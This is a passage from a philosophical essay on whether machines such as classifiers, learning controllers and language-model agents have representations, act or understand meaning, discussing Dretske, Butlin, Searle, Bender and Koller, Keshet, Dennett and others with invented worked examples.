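Beckermann gives a separate reason for denying that the bug wants anything. Its movements usually bring it to face the light, but it does not make them because they have that result. Suppose a version of the bug only turns to face the light. If somebody lifts it off the floor, its wheels spin until the battery runs down. If somebody sets it on a disc that rotates against it at the same speed, it keeps turning without ever facing the light, although it could succeed by staying still and letting the disc turn it. On this view, a system with real wants needs a mechanism that works out what each available movement would lead to and chooses one that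 reaches the goal.

These two conditions exclude the thermostat without appealing to laws of nature. The condition on representation is not very demanding, though. A working version of Wiener and Bigelow's anti-aircraft predictor would meet that condition if it kept predicting through a gap in the tracking data. Beckermann also sets aside the problem of error. If the second bug extrapolates wrongly, its state no longer matches the light, and he does not explain why that state is a false representation of the light rather than no representation at all.

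### A classifier for crumpled shirts

Campbell remarks that engineers could surely build a crumpled-shirt detector that worked most of the time, "just like we do". Machine learning has made this routine. Developers train a neural network on labelled photographs, and the network then picks out crumpled shirts of any colour or cloth in new photographs.

The classifier shows all three of Fodor's signs, at least on the surface. It outputs the label "crumpled shirt", its responses correlate more closely with crumpled shirts than with any simple physical property of the pictures, and a network trained differently would respond differently to the same picture. The label is weak evidence, for the same reason that "FIRE" in the door controller's packet is, but the other two signs do not depend on it. So either the classifier has representations or the criterion needs a further condition on how a system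 picks things out.

Campbell suggests a defence that Fodor and Pylyshyn could use here. A detector of this kind would detect typical properties of shirts, and would go wrong with shirts that lack those properties and with other things that have them. So the fact that the things are shirts would not explain its success. But people also recognize shirts by their typical properties, as Fodor's own account requires, so if the defence excludes the classifier, it seems to exclude Fred as well.

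Adversarial images make the exclusion more tempting. Researchers have known how to make them for more than a decade. Someone with access to a network's weights can calculate whether lightening or darkening each pixel would lower the score for "crumpled shirt", then change every pixel slightly in that direction. The photograph looks the same to a person, but the classifier may now confidently label it a toaster. It looks as though the classifier only ever responded to a pattern of pixels that happened to accompany crumpled shirts, and not to the shirts themselves. Fodor worried about this possibility when he asked how to tell real cases from the detection of a "locally coextensive" physical property.

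A mistake alone cannot prove this, because stunts fool Fred too. But the two mistakes are of different kinds. A stunt looks like an accident, and Fred will put his phone away if somebody tells him he is standing on a film set. The altered photograph looks no more like a toaster than the original did, and a classifier that takes in only pixels cannot use the information that someone has tampered with them. The classifier also fails to meet Pylyshyn's condition that physically identical stimuli can be taken in different ways, since after training the same pixels normally produce the same label. The pattern it relies on may be a real regularity in photographs of shirts that is too faint for people to notice. In that case, the classifier has learned something true about such photographs, though not what Fred knows about shirts.

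The natural further condition is therefore that the system must reach its conclusion by an inference that other information can change. This condition isn't arbitrary, because inference was part of Fodor's account from the start. But the criterion then depends mainly on inference rather than on nonnomic properties, and anyone applying it has to say which processes in a network count as inferences without assuming that the network's states have meanings. Another option is to look at how a state acquired its function through learning.

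Beckermann's condition for having a representation excludes the classifier even if nobody can fool it, because the classifier's state lasts only as long as the picture is there. Suppose that engineers put the same network into a laundry robot that keeps track of where the shirt lies while it turns away to fetch the iron. The robot would meet the condition, but an adversarial image would still fool it.

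## The view that meaning must explain the response

Fred Dretske worried that the meaning of a person's inner states might be irrelevant to what she does. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes his example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The meaning of her words is irrelevant to the shattering, since nonsense syllables at the same pitch would also break the glass. *It Is What You Think* quotes a passage in which Dretske compares the possibility that worried him to a brick breaking a window, where the fact that the brick came from Hoboken does not explain why the window broke.

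Fodor's criterion concerned whether a system has inner states with meanings. Dretske also asked when a state's meaning helps to explain what the state causes. He wrote that any theory of meaning on which it never does "can be rejected at the outset". His answer, developed mainly in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), also serves as a criterion of agency, under which a movement is an act only if the meaning of an inner state helps to explain why that state produces the movement.

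### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske argues that behaviour is a process in which an inner state, C, causes a movement, M. A rat's paw goes down both when the rat presses a lever and when an experimenter pushes the paw, but only the pressing is the rat's behaviour, because its main cause lies inside the rat. Dretske distinguishes the triggering cause, which sets the process off on a given occasion, from the structuring cause, which explains why C leads to M and not to some other movement.

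Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the difference with a garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. The heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the door's motor. This explains what triggered the opening, but not why anyone connected the thermostat to the door. The owner may have found that opening the door cools the house, wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or done it as a joke. More detail about the strip or the motor would not show which of these was the reason.

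Dretske treats people in the same way. A duke stands up because the queen has entered the room. Her entry triggers the process by causing him to believe that she is entering, and the belief makes him stand. Dretske holds that anyone who asks for the duke's reasons is asking for a structuring cause, which explains why this belief makes him stand rather than sit down or whistle.

### How a state comes to mean something

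The account now has to show that meaning can be a structuring cause. It begins with indication, a relation that does not require a mind. An unusually wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year, and in a dry region it may also indicate heavy rain that year. Lockery and Stich describe indication as strong correlation. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, defines it more strictly, as a relation in which the sign makes the condition certain, given normal background conditions. On either definition, indication resembles Grice's natural meaning. It is everywhere, and it cannot be false, so if a ring indicates heavy rain, heavy rain fell.

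Through learning, a state that indicates something becomes a state that can be false. Suppose that a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. Before training, several states of its brain already indicate the light, but none of them causes it to press the lever. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on and gets food. After enough repetitions, a state that indicates the light comes to cause the pressing. This would not have happened unless the food depended on the light, so the fact that the state indicates the light helps to explain why it now causes the rat to press the lever.

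Dretske says that the state thereby acquires the function of indicating the light. The state can fail to perform this function. If a reflection later puts the rat into the same state while the light is off, the state wrongly represents the light as on. The state now has a meaning, and Dretske counts it as a simple belief. Similarly, he treats the rat's desire for food as its tendency to form such links when a movement brings food.

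The strip in a thermostat also seems to qualify, since it controls the furnace because it indicates the temperature. But as Lockery and Stich explain, an engineer connected the strip to the furnace, knowing what it indicated and wanting to heat a house. The structuring explanation therefore depends on the engineer's beliefs and goals, which are what the account was supposed to explain, and the strip's meaning is derived from the engineer's purposes. The rat's own learning connected the brain state that indicated the light to the movement of its paw, and nobody had to know which state that was.

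### A ventilation controller that learns

A simple machine can meet Dretske's conditions. Suppose the building has a ventilation controller with two inner units, each either on or off and each linked to an extractor fan. In this invented example, the links start with a strength of 0, and training consists of 1,000 trials, 100 of them with smoke in the air. The controller runs the fan in every trial, scoring 9 points if there is smoke and losing 1 point if the air is clean. After each trial, the training program adds a thousandth of that trial's score to the link strength of every unit that was on.

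| | Trials on, with smoke | Trials on, in clean air | Points while on | Final strength of link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 90 | 18 | 90 × 9 − 18 = 792 | 0.792 |
| Unit B | 50 | 450 | 50 × 9 − 450 = 0 | 0 |

After training, the fan runs only if the links of the units that are on add up to more than 0.5, so unit A controls it and unit B has no influence. When smoke reaches a sensor and turns unit A on, the smoke is the triggering cause of what the controller does. The structuring cause is that, during training, unit A was on mainly when there was smoke. If unit A had been on equally often but regardless of smoke, in about 11 smoky trials and 97 clean ones, its link would have ended at 0.002. If kitchen steam later turns unit A on, the fan will run, and on Dretske's account unit A will falsely represent smoke.

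Unit A was also on in 18 clean trials, so under the strict definition it never indicated smoke. Dretske needs the looser definition for his account to cover learners that make mistakes during training, as most do.

An engineer could have set the link to 0.792 by hand, and the fan would run on the same occasions. Butlin (2022) reports in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that Daniel Dennett asked why the link has to come from learning and not from design or evolution. One reply is that plants would otherwise be agents. The scarlet gilia, one of Dretske's examples, has flowers that change colour at the height of summer, so some state inside it must correlate with the season and cause the change. But this reply only repeats the verdict Dretske wants, that plants are not agents. Butlin suggests a better reply, from Russell and Norvig's textbook, that an agent should be autonomous, meaning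 that it does not depend wholly on its designers' knowledge. The trained controller depends less on its engineer's knowledge of smoke than the hand-set one does. Butlin grants that a full defence of the learning requirement would need more than this.

Dretske concluded in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because nothing can be both artificial and a product of learning. This is hard to accept, because engineers build artificial neural networks and training then changes them. Butlin finds it surprising, since Dretske had already discussed learning in such networks. A reply from the same year, *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), distinguishes acquiring a state that represents something from having a state that comes to represent something. Engineers could install states that will predictably acquire meanings later. Unit A, for example, was in the controller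 from the start but came to represent smoke only through training.

### Learning from later consequences

Butlin's main objection is that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, was trained by supervised learning, on correctly labelled pictures, to sort images into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity inside it came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and because of this correlation it came to produce the output "panda". This is enough to meet Dretske's conditions, yet AlexNet does not seem to be pursuing anything. Like a heart, it has a function but is not an agent.

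Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN (Deep Q-Network), a system that learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning. DQN received the pixels on the screen and the changes in the score, but it was never told which move was correct. Its moves also affected what appeared on the screen next. A good move might not raise the score immediately but could make a high score possible later, so DQN had to learn the value of moves from what followed them.

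The method that made this possible, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each action it shifts the estimate in the direction of an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the action with the highest estimate in that state, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a more advanced ventilation controller faces a smoky room. Opening a window earns 1 point and ends the episode. Opening a damper earns nothing but lets the fan clear the smoke in the next step, which earns 10. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update adds half the error. The first time the controller opens the damper and runs the fan, its estimate for the fan rises to 5 and its estimate for the damper stays at 0. The second time, the error for the damper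 is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. The damper's estimate is now higher than the 1 point for opening the window, even though opening the damper earns nothing itself.

Butlin calls behaviour of this kind instrumental because the system produces an output for what it makes possible later. On his account, an agent must select some of its outputs as a result of learning that is sensitive to their instrumental value. Information about how outputs change later inputs must influence the learning process, and the process must work to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode, not just after a single output. AlexNet does not meet these conditions because its labels don't affect which picture comes next. Even if they did, its training method would not take that effect into account.

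Reward alone is not enough either. In "bandit" problems, named after slot machines, a system has to find out which of several choices brings the most reward. Butlin denies that systems for solving these problems are generally agents, because their choices do not change the situation they face next. The simple ventilation controller does not qualify either, because running the fan in one trial did not affect whether there was smoke in the next. A program that plans with a model its programmers supplied also does not qualify, because it has not learned. But a system whose developers stop its training once it plays well is still an agent, because what it learned still explains its moves.

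Butlin applied the account to language models in 2022. During training on text, a model's predictions do not affect what text it receives next. In use, its words do become part of its input, but this training could not have taught it to choose one word to set up a later one. Butlin concludes that a model with only this training is not an agent. He adds that a chatbot could become one if it could predict how a user would reply, evaluate the conversations that might follow, and choose its words accordingly.

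Developers have since widely used reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, in which a command at one step affects what the model reads at the next. A model trained this way seems to meet Butlin's conditions, at least for the outputs that the training explains. The loop of tools and memory that makes the building's program a "language-model agent" would not be enough by itself to meet them. If developers had trained the program's model only to predict text, opening the exits after a shout of "Fire!" would not be an act, even if it was useful.

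Whether the dog acts also depends on its past. If it has learned that running from alarmed shouts keeps it out of trouble, its running is an act on both Dretske's view and Butlin's. If it was born with a tendency to bolt at such sounds, its running is more like the person's flinch. The keyword detector's response is not an act on either view, because an engineer stored the pattern and connected it to the doors. Butlin accepts that the account should also be tested on living things, and would count it against his proposal if most animals turned out not to be agents.

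### What is left for meaning to do

Haugeland's worry that physical causes leave the mind no causal role, known as the exclusion problem, also applies to Dretske's account. *Hylomorphism and the Problem of Mental Causation (Part 1)* sets out one version of the problem as five claims that cannot all be true: (1) actions have mental causes; (2) they have physical causes; (3) the mental causes and the physical causes are distinct; (4) an action with more than one cause is overdetermined, like a death from two bullets when either alone would have killed; and (5) actions are not overdetermined.

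Dretske answers that the two kinds of explanation are compatible because they explain different things. Nerve impulses explain why a person's arm rises, while her reasons explain why she raises it, which for Dretske means why an inner state of hers causes that movement. This gives him a reply to Wittgenstein's question about the raised arm, but the problem seems to return at an earlier stage, when unit A's link was changing. Each change had a sufficient electrical cause inside the controller, and an engineer could account for the link's final strength of 0.792 by listing these causes without mentioning smoke.

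The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit offer a reply that does not depend on history. Suppose a sealed flask cracks as the water in it boils. One molecule hit the glass hard enough to break the first bond. The temperature also explains the crack, because it made it almost certain that some molecule would do this. Jackson and Pettit call this a program explanation, by analogy with a computer program, which ensures that electrical processes produce a result but is not itself one of those processes. Similarly, a person who believes there is a fire will leave whether she heard a shout, read a note or smelled smoke. The nerve impulses differ in each case, but her belief ensures that some set of them will take her outside, and an explanation that listed only the impulses would leave this out.

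This is a good reason to think that meaning can be explanatory in a physical world, but it gives less support to Dretske's criterion, because it applies equally to the thermostat. The fact that the strip indicates that the room is cold ensures that some current or other will start the furnace, no matter who connected the wires. Dretske also wanted meanings to be causes, while on Jackson and Pettit's account the higher-level property only guarantees that there will be a cause.

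Ludwig raises another objection, about the order of events. On Dretske's account, a state acquires its meaning by coming to control a movement because of what it indicates. By the time the state has a meaning, it already causes the movement, so its meaning cannot explain why it came to do so. The explanation is that the state indicated something earlier. A defender could say that citing the meaning is a way of referring to this earlier fact. Ludwig replies that it would then be mysterious why people cite meanings instead of the fact itself.

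Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, go further. They first argue that Dretske would have to distinguish meanings so finely that the result is deeply counterintuitive. They then argue that even these meanings are not the structuring causes. Facts about what a state carries information about are better candidates, but they argue that the actual structuring causes are facts about two things occurring together (co-instantiation). The ventilation controller shows why this is plausible. Unit A's link grew because unit A was on and smoke was present in the same 90 trials. Training would have produced the same link if those had been 90 coincidences and unit A had no reliable connection with smoke.

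If Hofmann and Schulte are right, Dretske has not shown that meaning itself explains behaviour. His view may still identify a real class of systems, those whose responses have been shaped by their own encounters with the world, but a kind of history would define that class, rather than a response to meaning. Butlin's account survives this objection better because its two conditions don't mention meaning and require only that the effects of past outputs explain present outputs.

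Another difficulty is that most human beliefs are not tied to a particular movement. Ludwig's example is the belief that somebody has insulted him, which might lead him to return the insult, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. A person who believes there is a fire may leave, look for an extinguisher or run upstairs to wake a child. If she has never done any of these things before, training cannot have linked the belief to them. Lockery and Stich similarly think the account fits simple conditioning in animals and the neuroscience of such learning, but is a poor model of human thought.

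Ludwig doubts that learning from reward could give a state the more flexible role it would need. Some of Butlin's examples make this doubt less convincing. One of them, R-Max, learns a table of what each action leads to and a table of how much reward each state brings, then uses both to calculate several steps ahead. If the rewards in the second table changed, the same entries in the first would lead to different actions. So reinforcement learning can produce inner states that are not tied to any one movement, though R-Max works only where the possible states are few enough to list.

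*Dretske and the causality of reasons* objects to comparing the duke with the thermostat. English uses "because" for both, but Dutch has "doordat" for causes and "aangezien" for reasons. A Dutch speaker can use "doordat" for the thermostat and "aangezien" for the duke, but not the other way round. This is evidence that people distinguish the two kinds of explanation, but reasons could still be causes, since a language can have a special word for one kind of cause, and Dutch also has a word, "omdat", that covers both.

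In *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* ("Understanding meaning as a mark of the mental"), Beckermann challenges Dretske's earlier claim that people can respond to the meaning of symbols while animals and machines respond only to the symbols themselves. Beckermann argues that having a meaning is not one of the properties through which a symbol can affect anyone, even a person, though some fact about the person can affect her behaviour. If so, the contrast between people and machines must lie in what goes on inside them, rather than in meaning acting directly on people.

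### The copy without a history

In a thought experiment of Davidson's, lightning strikes a swamp and the matter there happens to form an exact physical copy of a living adult, called Swampman. If someone shouts "Fire!", Swampman gets up and leaves, just as the original person would. But no learning has linked his inner states to his movements, so on Dretske's view those states mean nothing and his leaving is not an act.

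Many people find this absurd. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* expresses their reaction by adapting Shylock's speech from *The Merchant of Venice* to point out that Swampman has eyes and hands, and laughs if you tickle him. Ludwig makes the same objection with a less exotic case. If you became convinced that you came into existence five minutes ago, you would still cite your reasons to explain what you were doing, but on Dretske's view you would be wrong to do so. Ludwig also thinks it implausible that people who ask why somebody opened a window want to know about her distant past.

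Butlin accepts that Swampman is not at first an agent. A defender can add that Swampman's confidence about his own reasons is weak evidence, because he is equally confident that he remembers a childhood he never had. Swampman would also begin to learn at once, and Butlin holds that learners become agents gradually. But this defence is more convincing about Swampman's claims about his past than about his present behaviour. He can find the exit, go round a locked door and go back for his coat, and it is hard to believe that none of these is an action.

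Butlin describes a similar case that engineers can build, in which a system is trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learner's output for each input. The copy may behave in the same way as the original in every situation, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its own training was not sensitive to the later effects of its outputs. Such effects explain its behaviour only in that they helped to produce the examples it learned from. In practice the two systems will often behave differently in situations that the examples did not cover, so their histories are useful evidence about what they will do. If they always behaved the same way, they would differ only in their histories, and no test of their behaviour could show which was the agent.

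Read strictly, Butlin's criterion requires the system itself to have gone through the learning, which a new computer running a copy of a trained model's weights has not done. But whereas Swampman matches his original by coincidence, the copy has its weights because of what happened when the original produced its outputs. The original's learning therefore explains what the copy does as well. So a defender of the historical view can count the copy as an agent without counting Swampman as one, provided that a history can pass from one machine to another.

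## The view that machines handle only form

Butlin holds that the right kind of training can make a machine an agent. The philosopher John Searle argued that no program, however it was produced, could make a machine understand anything, because programs work only on the form of symbols, not their meaning. If he was right, the program that runs the building understands no more than the keyword detector does. It responds suitably to the characters "Fire!", but only the people who built it and use it know what those characters mean.

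### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argues against what he calls "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands stories. His example is a program from Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story never says so.

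Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others, and he can follow them by recognizing the symbols' shapes alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the symbols he hands back "answers". Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he still doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that its understanding "is zero", unlike his own limited understanding of German.

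The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the more general argument that Searle published in 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal.
2. Human minds have contents.
3. Form by itself neither constitutes content nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

The Chinese room story supports the third premise. The conclusion is weaker than the claim that machines cannot think, which Searle rejected. He regarded brains as machines and allowed that an artificial device with a brain's causal powers could think too. He also granted that brains run programs, in the sense that we can correctly describe them as doing so. He denied only that anything understands because it runs a program.

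Searle also thought it natural to attribute mental states to dogs, because their behaviour makes no sense otherwise and their bodies are made of the same sort of stuff as ours. On this view, a person who hears a shout of "Fire!" responds to its meaning, and a dog that hears it at least has a mind, but a language-model agent responds to meaning only if something besides its program enables it to.

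### Could the whole system understand?

According to the systems reply, the man in the room is part of a larger system that includes the rulebook, the stores of symbols and the scratch paper, and this system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorize the rules, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system, but he still wouldn't know that any of the symbols referred to hamburgers. He also objects that if processing information were enough for a part of him to understand Chinese, his stomach might understand something too.

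However, people's brains do many things that the people themselves cannot. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that parts of the brain solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though few cricketers could solve them. The philosopher David Cole imagines people outside the room asking in Chinese "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not describe Searle or depend on his beliefs and memories. If running the program did create understanding, it would not be Searle's, so his ignorance of Chinese does little to show that the program creates none.

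The systems reply is a good objection to Searle's proof, but it is not evidence that anything in the room understands Chinese. Searle complains that its defenders merely insist that the system must understand. They can at least distinguish the system from a stomach, which cannot answer questions about restaurants, but Searle would say that correct answers are not enough for understanding.

Paul and Patricia Churchland doubt that anyone's intuitions about the Chinese room are reliable. They imagine someone waving a magnet in a dark room, seeing no light, and concluding that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet produces waves, but they oscillate far too slowly to be visible. Similarly, a man with a rulebook works so slowly that people may fail to recognize any understanding that is there. The comparison shows only that such a mistake is possible. Physicists had independent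 evidence about light, but there is no equally settled theory of understanding.

### What a formal description leaves out

The first premise, that programs are purely formal, is plausible if a program is something like a text, but a text does nothing until a machine runs it. The philosopher David Chalmers makes this point with a parody: recipes are purely formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The conclusion is false because following a recipe also involves flour and an oven. Running a program likewise involves a physical device, whose states have causes and effects both inside and outside it.

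One can therefore describe a program without mentioning meaning, even if the states of the machine running it have meanings. The same is true of a brain. A neuroscientist could in principle list, without mentioning fire, every event in a person's brain between hearing a shout of "Fire!" and leaving, and nobody would conclude that the person had not understood the warning.

Searle answers that the physical details of a computer are irrelevant to its program. The man in the room could run the same program by opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes, and Searle finds it absurd that the man and the pipes together should understand Chinese. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that the program alone produces understanding. It is weaker against the view that a program also needs the right connections with the world, because two machines can run the same program while only one of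 them is connected to a smoke detector.

In the 1990s, Searle also argued that something is a computer only relative to an observer. He suggested that some pattern in the movements of a wall's molecules matches the structure of a word processor. Critics replied that a real computer must also do what its program requires when the input is different, and the wall would not respond correctly if a different key were pressed. If Searle were right about the wall, it would be misleading to say that machines handle only form, since even the form would depend on how people interpreted the machines.

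### From the robot reply to the octopus

According to the robot reply, a computer shut up in a room understands nothing, but it could understand if it were given a camera, arms and legs. Searle answers that this concedes that understanding takes more than handling symbols, and that the new parts would not help. If some of the Chinese symbols reaching the man came from the robot's camera, and some of those he handed back moved its legs, he wouldn't know it, and they would be just more symbols to him.

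Jerry Fodor replied that connections running through a little man in the robot's head may be the wrong ones, which doesn't show that no connections would work. The man's ignorance also matters no more here than in the systems reply. But Fodor admitted that nobody knew which connections were right, so his reply doesn't settle whether the building's program has them.

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted this dispute to systems that learn from text alone. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) summarize Bender and Koller's thought experiment in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. A hyper-intelligent octopus observes the messages between two stranded people, learns to predict them and eventually impersonates one of the two. It can keep up a plausible conversation until a good answer depends on circumstances it cannot observe. If the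 other person wrote that her hut was on fire and described what she had to hand, a good answer would require connecting words such as "bucket" with things the octopus had never come across. Bender and Koller conclude that a system exposed only to form cannot learn meaning, which they understand as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate.

The octopus could still learn a great deal. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, traces language models back to the hypothesis that a word's distribution across texts can represent its meaning. Early systems counted neighbouring words. If "fire" occurs 8 times near "smoke", 6 times near "alarm" and never near "bread", its list is (8, 6, 0). A standard measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists. If "blaze" has the list (3, 4, 0) and "lunch" has (0, 1, 7), the cosine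 is 0.96 for "fire" and "blaze" but only 0.08 for "fire" and "lunch". Current models learn their lists of numbers by predicting text and adjust them to the surrounding words, so "bank" gets a different list in "river bank" than in "savings bank".

These numbers reflect similarity in meaning, though no one has shown the system a fire. If a word's meaning is its relations to other words, the octopus may know what "fire" means. But the warning in the building was about an actual fire, and similarity between words doesn't connect them to it. Freire and colleagues note that the argument depends on treating meaning as a connection between words and things in the world.

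Many models developed since 2020 take in images as well as text. Language-model agents also receive the results of their commands, and developers may reward a model for outcomes, such as whether a program it wrote passes its tests. An octopus with a camera, a way to throw a bucket of water and a reward when the fire went out would be much less isolated than the original. These changes weaken Bender and Koller's argument considerably, because it depended on what the octopus could not observe. They don't affect Searle's answer to the robot reply, since the man could receive pictures and rewards as further symbols, along with instructions for revising his rulebook.

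### Keshet on sampling and commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, applies Searle's reasoning to current language models, including those that accept images and those that write out intermediate steps before answering. The main argument is that these models are not morally responsible. According to Keshet, only an agent that can bear commitments is morally responsible, and such an agent needs states with original meaning (Keshet says "intrinsic") and the ability to regard its actions as its own. Keshet argues that language models have neither.

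A state has original meaning if it means something by itself, and derived meaning if it means something only because someone interprets or designed it that way. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken. Keshet says that a thermometer showing 22°C in a freezing room is malfunctioning rather than mistaken, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks the outputs of language models also have only derived meaning, because training on text relates words only to other words. Image-and-text models are supposed to be little better, because studies have found that they often neglect the image and describe things that are not in it. But this is evidence that their connection with the world is weak, not that they have none, and people also misdescribe things they have barely looked at.

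Keshet's point about sampling concerns how software chooses a model's output. Suppose that after the shout, the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to opening the exits, 0.2 to asking a question and 0.1 to waiting. (Real models assign probabilities to one token at a time.) Software then picks one option at random according to these probabilities. An engineer can make the result more predictable by lowering a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The engineer can also set the software to pick the most probable option every time, so that it always opens the exits in this example.

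Keshet is surely right that this random draw is not a choice, since it would be odd if raising the temperature made a system more of an agent. But someone who thinks the model chooses can more plausibly identify the choice with the computation that made opening the exits so much more probable than waiting. Keshet says this computation is not a choice either, because it follows learned statistical patterns and the training rewards prediction, not truth. This reason is weak, because people can grasp truths even though evolution favoured survival and reproduction rather than truth. Grindrod likewise argues that we cannot settle the matter by looking at the training task, because what models learn from it has proved useful in many other tasks that involve meaning.

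The paper's account of training also leaves out reinforcement learning, which is an important part. Keshet writes that models are trained on the actual previous words and that sampling happens only afterwards. That is true of learning to predict text, but reinforcement learning rewards outputs sampled during training.

Keshet also claims that a model does not own its outputs as commitments. It may write that one ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. People also contradict themselves, but others can hold them to what they said. A user could show a model both statements and ask which it stands by. Keshet would count any reply, however sensible, as more pattern generation, so no reply could be evidence of a commitment. The claim about commitment therefore depends on the claim about original meaning, unless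 commitment is a status that people give one another.

Even if Keshet's argument succeeds, it doesn't show that language models never act. Dogs are not morally responsible and do not make promises, but a dog that runs from danger still seems to be acting.

### A vending machine in Panama

Searle and Keshet both assume that people's thoughts have a kind of meaning that a machine's states don't get from its makers. Daniel Dennett denies that anything has such meaning. He begins with an American vending machine that enters a certain state when someone inserts a quarter or one of certain metal slugs. The machine counts as a quarter detector that slugs can fool, rather than a quarter-or-slug detector, only because of what its makers and owners want it to do.

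Suppose that a soft-drinks company ships the machine to Panama to accept quarter-balboas. Those minted between 1966 and 1984 were struck from the same stock as American quarters, and the machine can't tell them apart. The state that used to mean "quarter" now means "quarter-balboa", and an American quarter now counts as a slug, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett says that if the machine had reached Panama by accident, its response to the first coin would have meant nothing.

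A defender of original meaning can agree so far, since this is only a machine. Dennett then imagines someone who wants to hibernate until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect her body. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers, make its own plans and perhaps form alliances with other robots. If its states have only derived meaning because she designed it to serve her interests, then people are in a similar position, because natural selection produced them as a means of preserving genes and their thoughts derive their meaning from that process. Dennett concludes that derived meaning is the only kind there is.

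A frog will snap at a lead pellet. Its eye may have wrongly signalled a fly, or correctly signalled a small dark moving thing. If both interpretations fit what the eye evolved to do equally well, Dennett accepts that no further fact determines which is correct, and that the same could be true of a person's thoughts.

Dennett acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with natural selection, which is that the robot's designer had purposes and evolution has none. If derived meaning depends on someone's interpretation or design, then people's thoughts don't have it, because nobody designed people. A defender of original meaning can say that it too has a history, but one that involves no interpreter. This preserves the distinction between original and derived meaning, but it doesn't show that machines have only derived meaning. Developers choose what to reward, but they don't choose most of the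 internal states that training produces, and usually don't know what those states are.

Searle has a different defence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to hold that original meaning must be at least potentially conscious, which would explain why people seem to know directly what they mean. But the dispute then depends mainly on whether machines can be conscious, and much less on the observation that programs are formal.

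### Where a machine's meanings could come from

Grindrod argues that philosophers have been applying the wrong kind of theory to language models. Most ask whether a model's states meet the conditions for having *thoughts* with meaning, and Grindrod thinks those states do not. But theories of what gives *words* meaning set different conditions, because a speaker can rely on a language that already exists. An ant that happens to trace "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand has not used the sentence, because its path has nothing to do with English, whereas a model's output depends on English throughout.

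Among other theories, Grindrod applies Ruth Millikan's, which holds that words have functions somewhat as organs do. Freire and colleagues explain that, for Millikan, an expression has truth conditions when it performs its function through a mapping between it and some state of affairs. Grindrod holds that models produce words by exploiting such a mapping, so their words are meaningful. When the building's loudspeaker plays "The east stairs are clear", the sentence is true or false depending on whether the stairs are clear, even if nobody intended to say it.

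This argument convincingly answers the charge that a model's output is noise, but it doesn't show that the model means anything by the words. A recorded announcement that the doors are closing is meaningful even though the recording doesn't mean anything by it. Freire and colleagues similarly argue that Millikan's theory cannot justify attributing mental properties to models, because it leaves open whether they carry out the mapping intentionally. The theory also concerns the words a system produces, while the question about the shout is whether the system's response depends on what the shout means.

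According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière answer that question about internal states by distinguishing five ways in which the states of a brain or machine could be grounded. They regard connection with the things the states refer to as the most important. They argue that causal and historical relations can give some models this connection even if the models have learned only from language. Training on human feedback strengthens the case, though they think some models can achieve the connection in limited domains without such training.

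If raters reward a model for correctly answering which of a building's exits lead outside, training strengthens whatever internal states helped it answer correctly. Some of those states may acquire the function of carrying information about exits without anyone interpreting them, as happened with Dretske's rat. But their function would depend on what the raters actually rewarded. If the raters preferred confident answers to correct ones, the states might have the function of tracking what sounds confident. Rewards based on outcomes, such as whether people got out of the building in a drill, would connect the states more strongly to the exits themselves.

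Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that such a model understands language. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks how much the grounding matters if it is not evidence of understanding. It matters a good deal to the dispute with Searle, because it would mean that a machine's states can be about the world without an interpreter. It would not guarantee that those states control what the machine does, and experiments on particular models are needed to find out whether they do.

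## The view that only a self-maintaining being can act

A machine could have states that are about the world even if nothing in the world mattered to it. Enactivists, who explain minds through the ways living things keep themselves going, think machines differ from agents because nothing matters to a machine. They hold that an input means something only to a being for which things can go well or badly, and that this is true only of a being that produces and maintains itself. A fire could destroy both the keyword detector and the person, but only the person's body constantly works to keep itself in existence.

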